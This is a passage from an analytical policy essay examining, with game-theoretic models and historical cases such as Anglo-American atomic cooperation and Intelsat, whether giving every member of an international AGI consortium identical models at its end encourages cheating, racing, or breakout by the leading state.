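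An equal endowment also gives members a reason to withhold ideas from the consortium, because any idea their scientists contribute will end up with every rival. Unpublished results are the easiest part of the package to hold back. If many members withhold ideas, the consortium's last model will be worse than it could have been, and a member will be more likely to surpass it with private additions.

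Equal endowments still limit how far an honest member can fall behind a cheat. The honest member might otherwise find itself years behind, but with the endowment it trails only by whatever the cheat managed to add, and it has the know-how to start catching up. The argument's last premise should instead be that a state that cannot gain *much* of a lead will not spend *much* on a secret programme.

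### A pact in which the sharing continues

One way to limit private additions is to share only with states that exercise restraint. Stafford and Trager examine this kind of bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and measures each state's knowledge of basic AI by the number of discoveries it has. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The state that is ahead then chooses how many of its discoveries to share. As the game proceeds, the states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit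 of those that only it has.

Eventually some discovery produces transformative AI and ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be. The winner benefits in every period from then on, and the loser is harmed.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and the race resumes, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

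The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader gives away old discoveries and in return is certain to win. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether the pact holds depends on how far the leader is ahead. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one. With only the leader doing research, transformative AI would take 25 periods on average. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. If the loser loses only 1 per period, the pact fails at every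 gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share in order to avoid it. Other values give a wider range of workable gaps.

An equal endowment eliminates the gap between members, and evenly matched states may race harder. Stafford and Trager also point out that a lump-sum payment cannot keep a laggard out of a race, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A member could likewise take an endowment delivered all at once on the consortium's last day and keep racing.

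The comparison with money also supports sharing know-how. If the leader pays the laggard in regular instalments, the laggard falls further behind, until the leader no longer fears it and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so in some cases it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard capable of racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Members with the consortium's know-how could likewise respond to cheating by resuming their own development, which might deter some cheating.

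A consortium could get closer to the pact by continuing to share research after the sunset. Each year, members might exchange all research up to a certain date and cut off anyone who was secretly working ahead. Stafford and Trager suggest the same cutoff-date formula for measuring what the leader owes. Members who raced after the sunset would then risk losing access to the shared research, but the consortium would have replaced a clean ending with another long agreement.

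### Monitoring what members add

The natural reply to the objection that equal endowments set a floor but no ceiling is that monitoring must cover private additions as well as the contents of the package. The last row of the table shows that raising the chance of detecting the small team from 10% to 50% makes running it not worth the risk.

The pact can survive imperfect monitoring. In one extension of their model, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. The pact still holds in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents are very harmful, because the laggard would rather receive discoveries than fund its own research. This is less reassuring for a consortium in its final months, when sharing is about to stop.

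*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two countries, one six months behind the other, and estimates how the need for monitoring changes over time. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.74 months. The leader would then have less time to respond, so monitoring would have to be closer. Once the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond, which happens in month 18.9 in Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement does not work even at the start.

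These dates rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative forecast, and they do not apply directly to a consortium. A consortium keeps improving its model, so a secret programme would find it harder to catch up. But compute would also grow during the consortium's exclusive right, and members have less to lose from expulsion as the sunset approaches. Monitoring would have to become stricter as it became more expensive. Gan also finds that the response window is shorter when the two countries are more alike, which is a problem for a rule intended to make members more alike.

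Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspectors looking for private additions, some of them from rival states, would also see a member's most valuable research. A member might therefore refuse inspection even if it had added nothing.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to make inspection easier by outlawing activities regardless of motive. An inspector who found a secret uranium mine would not have had to prove what it was for. A consortium could do the same with large training runs by treating any unreported run as a breach. This would work fairly well for additions that need a lot of compute, but badly for new ideas, which leave little trace. An inventor could wait to test one at full scale until the consortium ends and large training runs are legal again.

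Members could close that gap by also agreeing to report or limit large training runs after the sunset. The equal endowments would still give each member a minimum capability, but most of the restraint would come from this agreement.

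## Whether evenly matched states race harder

The harder a member expects states to race after the consortium ends, the more reason it has to seek a head start by preparing in secret. If every member receives the same models and know-how, the race would start roughly level, at least in those respects, and economists who study contests have found that evenly matched rivals often spend the most. Whether this applies to an AGI consortium depends largely on what the inherited models can be used for.

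### Spending in a level contest

In the simplest model, two states compete for one prize, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100 and the states spend *x* and *y*, the first state expects

100 × x ÷ (x + y) − x.

If one state spends x units of effort on a prize worth 100 and its rival spends y, one more unit adds about 100 × y ÷ (x + y)² to the first state's expected winnings. Each state keeps spending until its gain from another unit falls to 1. This happens for both when each spends 25, so together they use up 50, half the value of the prize.

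Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, and it can also describe research. In the patent races that Glenn Loury analysed in 1979, each firm waits a random time for its breakthrough, and investment shortens the expected wait. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains that a firm's chance of being first then takes the Tullock form. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) adds that the two games are strategically equivalent if the firms are patient. Impatient firms also care about when the discovery comes. Governments may well be impatient too, so the numbers below are a guide to the direction of each effect but not its size.

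A gap between the rivals usually reduces spending. If one state's effort is *k* times as productive as the other's, both spend the same amount, and the total is 200k ÷ (1 + k)². That comes to 50 when *k* is 1, 32 when it is 4 and less than 17 when it is 10. The stronger state can spend less and still probably win, while the weaker one gains little from its effort. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), a study of darts, calls this the common wisdom on unequal contests. Similarly, the literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) says that in models of research races with several stages, firms are most willing to step up their research when they are close together.

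There are exceptions. In another version of the darts model, the weaker player at first tries harder against a stronger opponent, and eases off only once the opponent is good enough. A state that fears for its survival might keep trying for a long time.

### An end product or a means of further research

Suppose first that the consortium's final models are worth 20 units of effort in the contest but do not help with further research. Each state still wants 25 units on its side, so a state that has the models adds only 5. Together, the two states add 30 units if only one has the models (5 plus 25) and 10 if both do.

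Now suppose the models are a research tool that makes effort four times as productive. If only one state has the tool, each state spends 16, for a total of 32, and the state with the tool wins four times out of five. If both have it, the advantage cancels out, because 4x ÷ (4x + 4y) equals x ÷ (x + y). Each state goes back to spending 25, for a total of 50.

| What the final models are | Total spending if neither state has them | If one has them | If both have them |
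|---|---|---|---|
| A finished stock worth 20 units | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| A tool that makes effort four times as productive | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Both a stock and a tool | 50 | 27 | 40 |

The last row is probably closest to an AGI, which could run a power grid or a missile defence as soon as it arrived and could also do research. Sharing such a model raises spending from 27 to 40, still less than the 50 the states would spend without it.

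So the effect of an equal endowment depends on whether the models are mainly an end product or a tool for further research, and on what would happen to them without the rule. If one member would otherwise keep the models, sharing a research tool increases spending by more than half. If the members would otherwise destroy them, sharing the tool doesn't change spending, but each unit of spending produces four times as much research. The two states then do 200 units' worth of research instead of 50, and each new system arrives sooner. The amount of research probably matters more for safety than the size of the budgets.

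A model that can do AI research might still not lead to much better models if there is little left to discover, or if the members agree not to train successors. A consortium that ended late, when improvements had become slow and expensive, would hand over something closer to an end product than one that ended during rapid progress. Few people could tell in advance whether the sunset date would fall in a period of slow or rapid progress.

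Sharing may also reduce the value of coming first. Two states that share the tool spend half the value of the prize, so they spend less than the 32 of the unequal case if the prize is worth less than 64.

### How much care a level race allows

The main danger of a race is that states hurry, though high spending is also wasteful. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argues that openness could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. By openness he mostly means releasing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly and continuously. If several developers are close together, a developer may lose the race by using any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. Bostrom is more favourable towards openness about safety methods and goals, and he acknowledges that openness in general may make a small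 group less likely to monopolise the benefits.

An equal endowment differs from openness in Bostrom's sense because members share only once and only among themselves. They start level but can drift apart, whereas continuous publication keeps helping laggards catch up. If members went on sharing after the consortium ended, his argument would apply more directly. They would still have a motive to do research, because copying an idea takes time and effort. Bostrom notes that the originator of an idea can profit from even a brief period of exclusive possession, and in a race to superintelligence that might be enough to win.

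Emery-Xu and colleagues formally model the trade-off between speed and safety. Two states with their own research capabilities each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much a state minds losing. When decisiveness, *m*, is zero, luck decides the winner, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win.

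In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to 1. If η is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk. A lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance. If the states are level, both have zero safety and disaster is certain.

Less decisive races are more forgiving. For two states that are exactly level, the payoffs in the model imply that each chooses a safety of

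2 ÷ (m × η),

again up to 1. With η still at 0.9, level states take no risk when *m* is 2, but they accept a 63% chance of disaster when it is 6 and 89% when it is 20. Nobody has measured *m* for AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one party could win a race to AGI or superintelligence, which suggests a very decisive race, although they allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, since everyone then knows how effort turns into results. The successor to a model that every member already has, along with the recipe for it, seems to fit that description well. The endowment might therefore make the race more decisive as well as more level.

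Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. The United States then drastically increased its spending, and its scientists continued despite a fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere, though their calculations suggested this was improbable.

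In the model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut back on safety when they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does, except when decisiveness is high. In the illustration that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, the change comes at an *m* of about 6. Members with equal endowments would know that they were close, at least in AI models, which would push them to cut back on safety. They could not get the reassurance of learning that they were far apart.

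The endowment would still protect member states from some expensive mistakes, because a state that holds the same final model as its rivals is less likely to believe that they are years ahead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

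Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, to illustrate the danger of learning that a rival is close. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority but changed his mind after Sputnik's launch in October 1957, and an American satellite reached orbit four months later. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Americans learned from Sputnik both that the race was close and that they were behind, and either could explain the hurry.

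Enmity (η) and the number of states running risky tests also matter in the model after the consortium ends. If the endowment means that a state loses less by coming second, η falls. Halving η doubles the safety that evenly matched states choose, unless they have already reached the maximum. With *m* at 6, this cuts the chance of disaster from 63% to 26%. If both states run risky tests, so that the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. With η at 0.9 and both states ignorant of their capabilities, their safety then falls by 45% unless it was already at the maximum. Every member that trains a successor to the inherited AI model would add risky tests.

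Closeness is not the main danger in every race model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between competitors increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. Equal endowments might therefore still be the safer choice for bitter rivals.

### How long equals could keep a pause

Members could try to avoid the race by agreeing not to develop AI models beyond those they inherited. Gan also applies the model of a pause to countries that are more alike. Two states that agreed to stop just after receiving identical AI models would be in much the same position.

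Each country in the game either pauses or advances in secret. With the values Gan chose, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, 1 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1. A country is therefore indifferent between advancing and pausing when the chance of timely detection is about 32%.

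Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost of 27, that pays for enough monitoring to find a secret programme in 18 months on average. The chance of detection then reaches 32% after 6.89 months, the critical window below which the agreement fails.

In the main case, growing compute shortens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to the length of the critical window by month 18.9. The follower needs as long as 12 months to close a six-month gap because it relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer remain to copy as it gets closer.

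Countries with equal capability do not have this protection. A country that advances in secret takes the lead immediately, and if any lead is decisive, no affordable amount of inspection is fast enough. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be to decide the contest, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the modeled period. The table gives the last month in which two equal countries can sustain a 36-month pause. The figures in the right-hand column come from applying Gan's formula with monitoring at half the cost.

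| Lead that decides the contest | Assumed monitoring cost | Half that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | never | month 10.9 |
| 9 months | month 5.7 | month 19.6 |
| 12 months | month 12.4 | month 26.2 |
| 18 months | month 22.8 | nearly the whole pause |

At the assumed cost, evenly matched states cooperate until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but never cooperate if a six-month lead is enough. These dates depend on illustrative inputs, not estimates, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The comparison between cases is more useful than any single date. It partly favors equality, because evenly matched states can keep the pause longer than the unequal pair in the main case if an 18-month lead is needed.

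Gan also examines smaller steps towards equality. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, and makes all its progress through its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for. In this example, the agreement could begin only if such a follower were at least 11.6 months behind.

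Cooperation lasts longer when the stakes are equal. In the main case, each country expects half of the control over the outcome if they race, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. Identical AI models might bring the members' expectations closer, which would help keep both in the agreement even though each would have less time to catch the other cheating.

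Cheaper monitoring matters a lot when states are evenly matched. At half the assumed cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and the pair that could never cooperate at the full cost can do so for most of a year. The follower with the leader's compute also becomes manageable, because its 4.4 months now exceed the minimum. A former consortium might be able to monitor cheaply more easily than strangers could, because it already has records of past training runs, agreed inspection methods and staff who know where to look, provided that the members keep them after the sunset.

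A shared safety programme would also help sustain cooperation. In a version of Gan's main case, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, under inspection, for as long as both comply. This makes pausing safer and therefore more attractive, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. If the endowment included the consortium's safety methods, members would have a common starting point for such a programme, but they would still have to continue the work.

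### Whether equals would hold back on their own

Rivals who can harm each other equally may also deter each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how this could work between two firms developing AI, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

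Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The result depends on how the risk compares with two thresholds:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

If the risk is below the lower threshold, evenly matched firms that have reached the safe limit cannot keep to a safe pace, because each gains by racing even when the other races too. Above the higher threshold, restraint is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the thresholds, either outcome can occur. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. With safety progress at half of top speed, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

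In this model, evenly matched firms hold back together, while a firm that is behind races until it catches up and the leader has to decide whether to wait for it. This is an argument for an equal endowment, since members would start level and could skip the race to catch up. The argument works only if the inherited models are not too far beyond what people can handle safely. Evenly matched firms that are well past that point keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period without growth while they were still exposed to the disaster. A consortium that ended with a model it could not control would leave its members in this position.

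In the model, the disaster also ends both firms' profits, and both firms know how large the risk is. Governments that disagreed about the danger, or thought their own side would survive it, would have less reason to hold back.

In Gan's model, a more frightening race does not always produce more restraint. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the necessary monitoring costs too much. Gan's results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because a country that cheats in Gan's game cannot stop, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms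 can change speed at any time.

Restraint between equals also depends on what they can see of each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose newest systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can use that time to build a lead that its rival will never close, even if the rival races as soon as it finds out. At moderate levels of risk, firms hold back only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms to shorten it. Members of a former consortium would know exactly what everyone held on the last day, but that knowledge would soon be out of date.

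*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that trust matters as well, using a different model in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If they find out very slowly, both may go on until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. The same can happen when each thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop. When trust is moderate, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops first until detection is so fast that waiting gains almost nothing.

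## Why the leading member may break the agreement first

Giving every member the same models and know-how reduces the lead of whichever member is ahead. That lead can be large even in a joint project, because one member may host the main data centres, own most of the chips or have supplied most of the researchers. The leading member knows years in advance when this loss will come. Rendall and colleagues note that writers on international relations since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war.

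### A loss with a date attached

War destroys wealth, so two states could always do better by agreeing on a division than by fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose one state is strong today but expects to weaken. Its rival can promise not to exploit this later, but no court can enforce the promise, and the rival will want better terms once it is stronger. The declining state foresees this and attacks while it is still strong. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

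An equal endowment is a milder case because the other members only catch up with the leader, but the leader may still lose less by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Suppose it holds 70% of the value at stake (the wealth, security and influence that AGI will bring) and expects to hold 50% after the consortium ends. If it broke the agreement, it would lose 15 points through sanctions, lost trade and wasted effort, leaving it with 55%. It would therefore break the agreement unless the other members compensated it with more than five points.

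Now suppose that without the endowment the leader would pull further ahead, to 80%, and that the other members would lose five of their 30 points in a breakout. For simplicity, the others act as one.

| Member | Share if it waits, no endowment | Share if it waits, equal endowment | Share if it breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 50 | 55 |
| The others together | 20 | 50 | 25 |

In this example, without the endowment, the other members break out and the leader is content to wait. The endowment reverses this, so the temptation to break out moves to the leader, the member best able to act on it.

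A leader that hosts the consortium's servers can break out by refusing to hand over the models, without the years of secret building a laggard would need. The best time to refuse is probably just before the copies go out, because until then the leader has both its lead and the benefits of membership. The other members would have very little time to respond and might get no warning. Placing full copies in several states from the start would make a refusal less useful, although the leader would then lose its lead earlier.

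### What the others can credibly offer

The leader has to believe that it will receive the five points of compensation, even if they sound small. Powell gives a way to work out how much the rising side can credibly promise. In future, the rising side will not accept less than it could secure by its own strength, so the most it can credibly offer the leader is what remains after it takes that share.

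Suppose the other members could secure 40 of 100 points by confronting the leader after the sunset. They can then credibly promise the leader up to 60, which is more than the 55 it would get by breaking out, so a deal is possible. If confrontation is less damaging and they could secure 48, they can credibly promise only up to 52, so the leader breaks out. The endowment contributes to this problem because it puts the others in a stronger position to demand more.

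Other members could compensate the leader for giving up its lead. Payments made before the sunset would not depend on anyone's later goodwill, but the leader could accept them and still refuse to hand over the models. If members promised to pay after the sunset, the leader would have two reasons to doubt them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses both in asking how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. First, if AI brings enormous growth, sums that look large today may be too small to hold anyone to a promise. Second, governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, so even a sincere promise may not last.

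Uncertainty may also restrain the leader. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would misuse that advantage, which would make them easier to reassure. A leader also needs less compensation if it is unsure whether its breakout would work or expects its share to recover after the sunset.

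Better monitoring does not solve this problem. In Powell's model, states can fight even when each knows everything about the other's strength and aims. He points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Likewise, the leading member might learn from inspections before the consortium ends exactly how much it was about to lose.

Powell also describes two motives for fighting that would make the leader's position worse. A state may fight because deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If the leader lost six points to defending itself against its new equals, equality would be worth only 44 to it. A government may also choose a conflict that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power.

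Handing the models over in stages might help. Powell considers bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Conceding these weakens a state in later bargaining, and AI models are similar. Powell discusses a bargaining model by the political scientist James Fearon in which states avoid war as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. Each demand is the most the weakening state will accept. A concession that causes a sudden jump in power can lead to war.

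Powell adds that when conflict destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and both states are patient, the jump in one side's chance of winning must be at least

d ÷ (1 − d)

to make fighting certain. If a conflict would destroy a fifth of the value, that is 25 percentage points. If it would waste only a twentieth, about five points are enough. A breakout that consisted of little more than keeping the files might well be cheap in this sense.

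Sharing the models and know-how in stages helps only if the members can adjust the terms as they go. Otherwise, a leader that loses its 20 points in four steps of five still ends up with 50 instead of 55, so a patient leader would break out before the first step. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on the same problem, also finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war.

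### How much a state minds losing ground

In the example so far, the leader cares about its share and not about the total. If the endowment made everyone richer, half of a larger total could be worth more than 55% of the present one. The break-even total is 110, half of which is 55. If equal endowments raised the total from 100 to 120, the leader would get 60 by staying, so it would stay if it cared only about its own wealth but still leave if it cared only about its share.

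Political scientists call the first concern absolute gains and the second relative gains, and they disagree about how much the second prevents cooperation. Joseph Grieco argues that states mainly want to stop others from gaining on them, because no higher authority protects them. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that this concern hinders cooperation when there are only two states, but argues that it matters less as the number of states grows.

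For example, a deal between states A and B might be worth 10 points to A and 12 to B. If they are the only two states, A loses two points relative to B. If three other states are outside the deal, A also gains ten points relative to each of them, so it may want the deal even if it cares only about its rank.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Powell explained a state's concern for relative gains by the constraints it faces, without assuming a fixed preference for being ahead. On that view, a state should worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use those gains against it.

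This is not very encouraging for an AGI consortium. The models would have military uses, so members would have good reason to worry about each other's gains. Having more members would also help less than in the example, because an equal endowment lets every other member gain on the leader at once. The leader would gain only on states outside the consortium. If its main rival is outside, it may accept equality with its allies in order to stay ahead of that rival. If its main rival is a member, as China would be if it joined, the leader's situation is close to the two-state case.

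### Keeping the rules and contributing less

A leader can protect itself without breaking out. It can send its second-best researchers to the consortium, keep the best in permitted work at home, and withhold promising results until the consortium ends. Every member has some reason to withhold ideas that its rivals will inherit, but the leader has the most to hold back.

Members may also contribute too little without hiding anything. Suppose ten members share the results equally, and one of them pays 1 unit for a research team that produces benefits worth 3. Each member receives 0.3, so the one that pays loses 0.7, although the group gains 2. Each would therefore prefer to free-ride, sharing the benefits while the other nine pay.

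This problem is easier to avoid when the benefit is money. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States would own 52% of the organisation, so it would collect 1.56 of those 3 units if the benefit came as profit, and would willingly pay for the team. Early Intelsat gave all its members free access to technical data, but Forethought notes that they received contracts in proportion to their investment, provided their firms could compete on price and quality. An AGI consortium could likewise give its members equal models and unequal profits. This would do more to reduce free-riding than to reduce withholding, because profits might not make up for a lost military advantage.

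The choice of members matters too. In a model of international cooperation by Stone and his co-authors, a large leading state tends to form a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leading state forms a broader one whose members contribute little. If that applies here, an agreement to give every member the same package would be easier to sustain among a few states that each contribute a lot than among dozens that joined mainly to receive it.

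### Britain and the American bomb

The United States and Britain promised to share know-how during the Second World War, but the Americans largely stopped doing so once the war was over. The British atomic project, Tube Alloys, had begun in 1941, a year before the Manhattan Project, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). Cooperation had already broken down by early 1943. The State Department's *List of papers* includes a request from Winston Churchill in February 1943 to resume it, and another in March asking for a reply.

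Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). It described building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic as a waste of wartime resources. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or share information about it without each other's consent. They would exchange research fully, but would share information about designing, building and running large plants only under case-by-case arrangements, when it helped to finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

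Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944, agreeing that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. After Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill's note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, accompanied a photograph of the document that a trusted officer had flown out.

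In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another statement, which called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how little cooperation followed. Britain asked for help building reactors to make plutonium. American officials worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and about how a new agreement would affect talks at the United Nations.

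Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, told Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium supplies, where they benefited, but much less where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant help with building plants.

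Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which cut Britain off from most of the information it wanted. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952, nine years after the Quebec Agreement.

Britain did have some leverage. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Arneson reports that the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947 mainly to get this ore. Under the agreement of January 1948, it obtained most of the supply, and the two countries agreed on nine areas for exchanging information. The United States still shared less than Britain wanted, which Arneson attributes to the McMahon Act.

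The case supports the worry that the leader may break the agreement first. The Americans needed British help less once the bomb worked, and they read the promise more narrowly as that need declined. The wording let them withhold what mattered without denouncing the agreement. The promise was also secret, and was not published as a government paper until 1954, according to UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943). A private understanding between two leaders gave Britain little protection against a new president and the legislature. Britain had stopped competing in order to join the common project, so it had little to fall back on. A member of an exclusive AGI consortium might be in the same position.

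But the two governments never promised each other identical final products. The Quebec Agreement restricted the sharing of plant know-how, so Britain had never secured a right to some of what it later lacked. The governments had not agreed on a date for an exchange, and American officials had reasons for caution besides protecting their lead. The case is therefore better evidence about vague promises of future help than about a public treaty that lists the files to be shared. It is still a reason for concern, because the two countries were close allies and an AGI consortium might include rivals.

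### What the United States gained by giving up control of Intelsat

The United States accepted a planned loss of influence in Intelsat. It held 60.1% of the votes at the start in 1964, and the interim rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, which everyone expected to be less favourable to it. Under the rules that took effect in 1973, its vote could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, lost its role as manager.

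Forethought explains that the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to choose the kind of satellite before anyone else did. The American telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly have served rich countries. Washington preferred satellites that could also reach developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The first Intelsat satellite went up eight months after the interim agreement, and by 1969 the system covered every continent. By the time the United States lost control of Intelsat, it had already made the decisions it cared about most.

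In the earlier example, the United States received its compensation before its share fell, so it did not have to rely on a later promise. A leading member of an AGI consortium might accept a similar bargain if it could choose the safety rules, the location of the data centres and the first uses of the models.

The loss was also smaller than it looks, because all sides expected the American technical lead to shrink anyway. If the leader in the example expected to fall from 70% to 55% without the endowment, the endowment would lower that figure by only five points. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

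The United States did not share everything with Intelsat. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. The United States could give up votes over civilian communications while keeping its military technology separate. The military uses of a general-purpose model would be much harder to separate. Even in Intelsat, American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. A reluctant leader might likewise keep finding reasons to postpone an AGI consortium's planned end.

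### Whether Plan A asks too much of the leader

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports Plan A's rule that companies open nearly all of their research, on safety grounds. But in a July 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she warns that the rule would require the United States to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead is compute, which Plan A would also regulate. She expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement with outside auditors.

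Under an equal endowment, every member would receive the weights as well as the research, so the leader would probably lose even more on the day the endowment took effect. The advantage for the leader is that this loss would come at the end, after years in which it might have used its position.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes. The United States and China would see each other's research and could destroy each other's compute, but otherwise they could only bargain and threaten. The critique adds that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could come out ahead by triggering the destruction, and that American leaders would foresee this and refuse to sign. The same problem arises when every member receives the same models and know-how and the main penalty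 for a breach is the collapse of the agreement, because the member that would lose least from the collapse has the least reason to avoid it.

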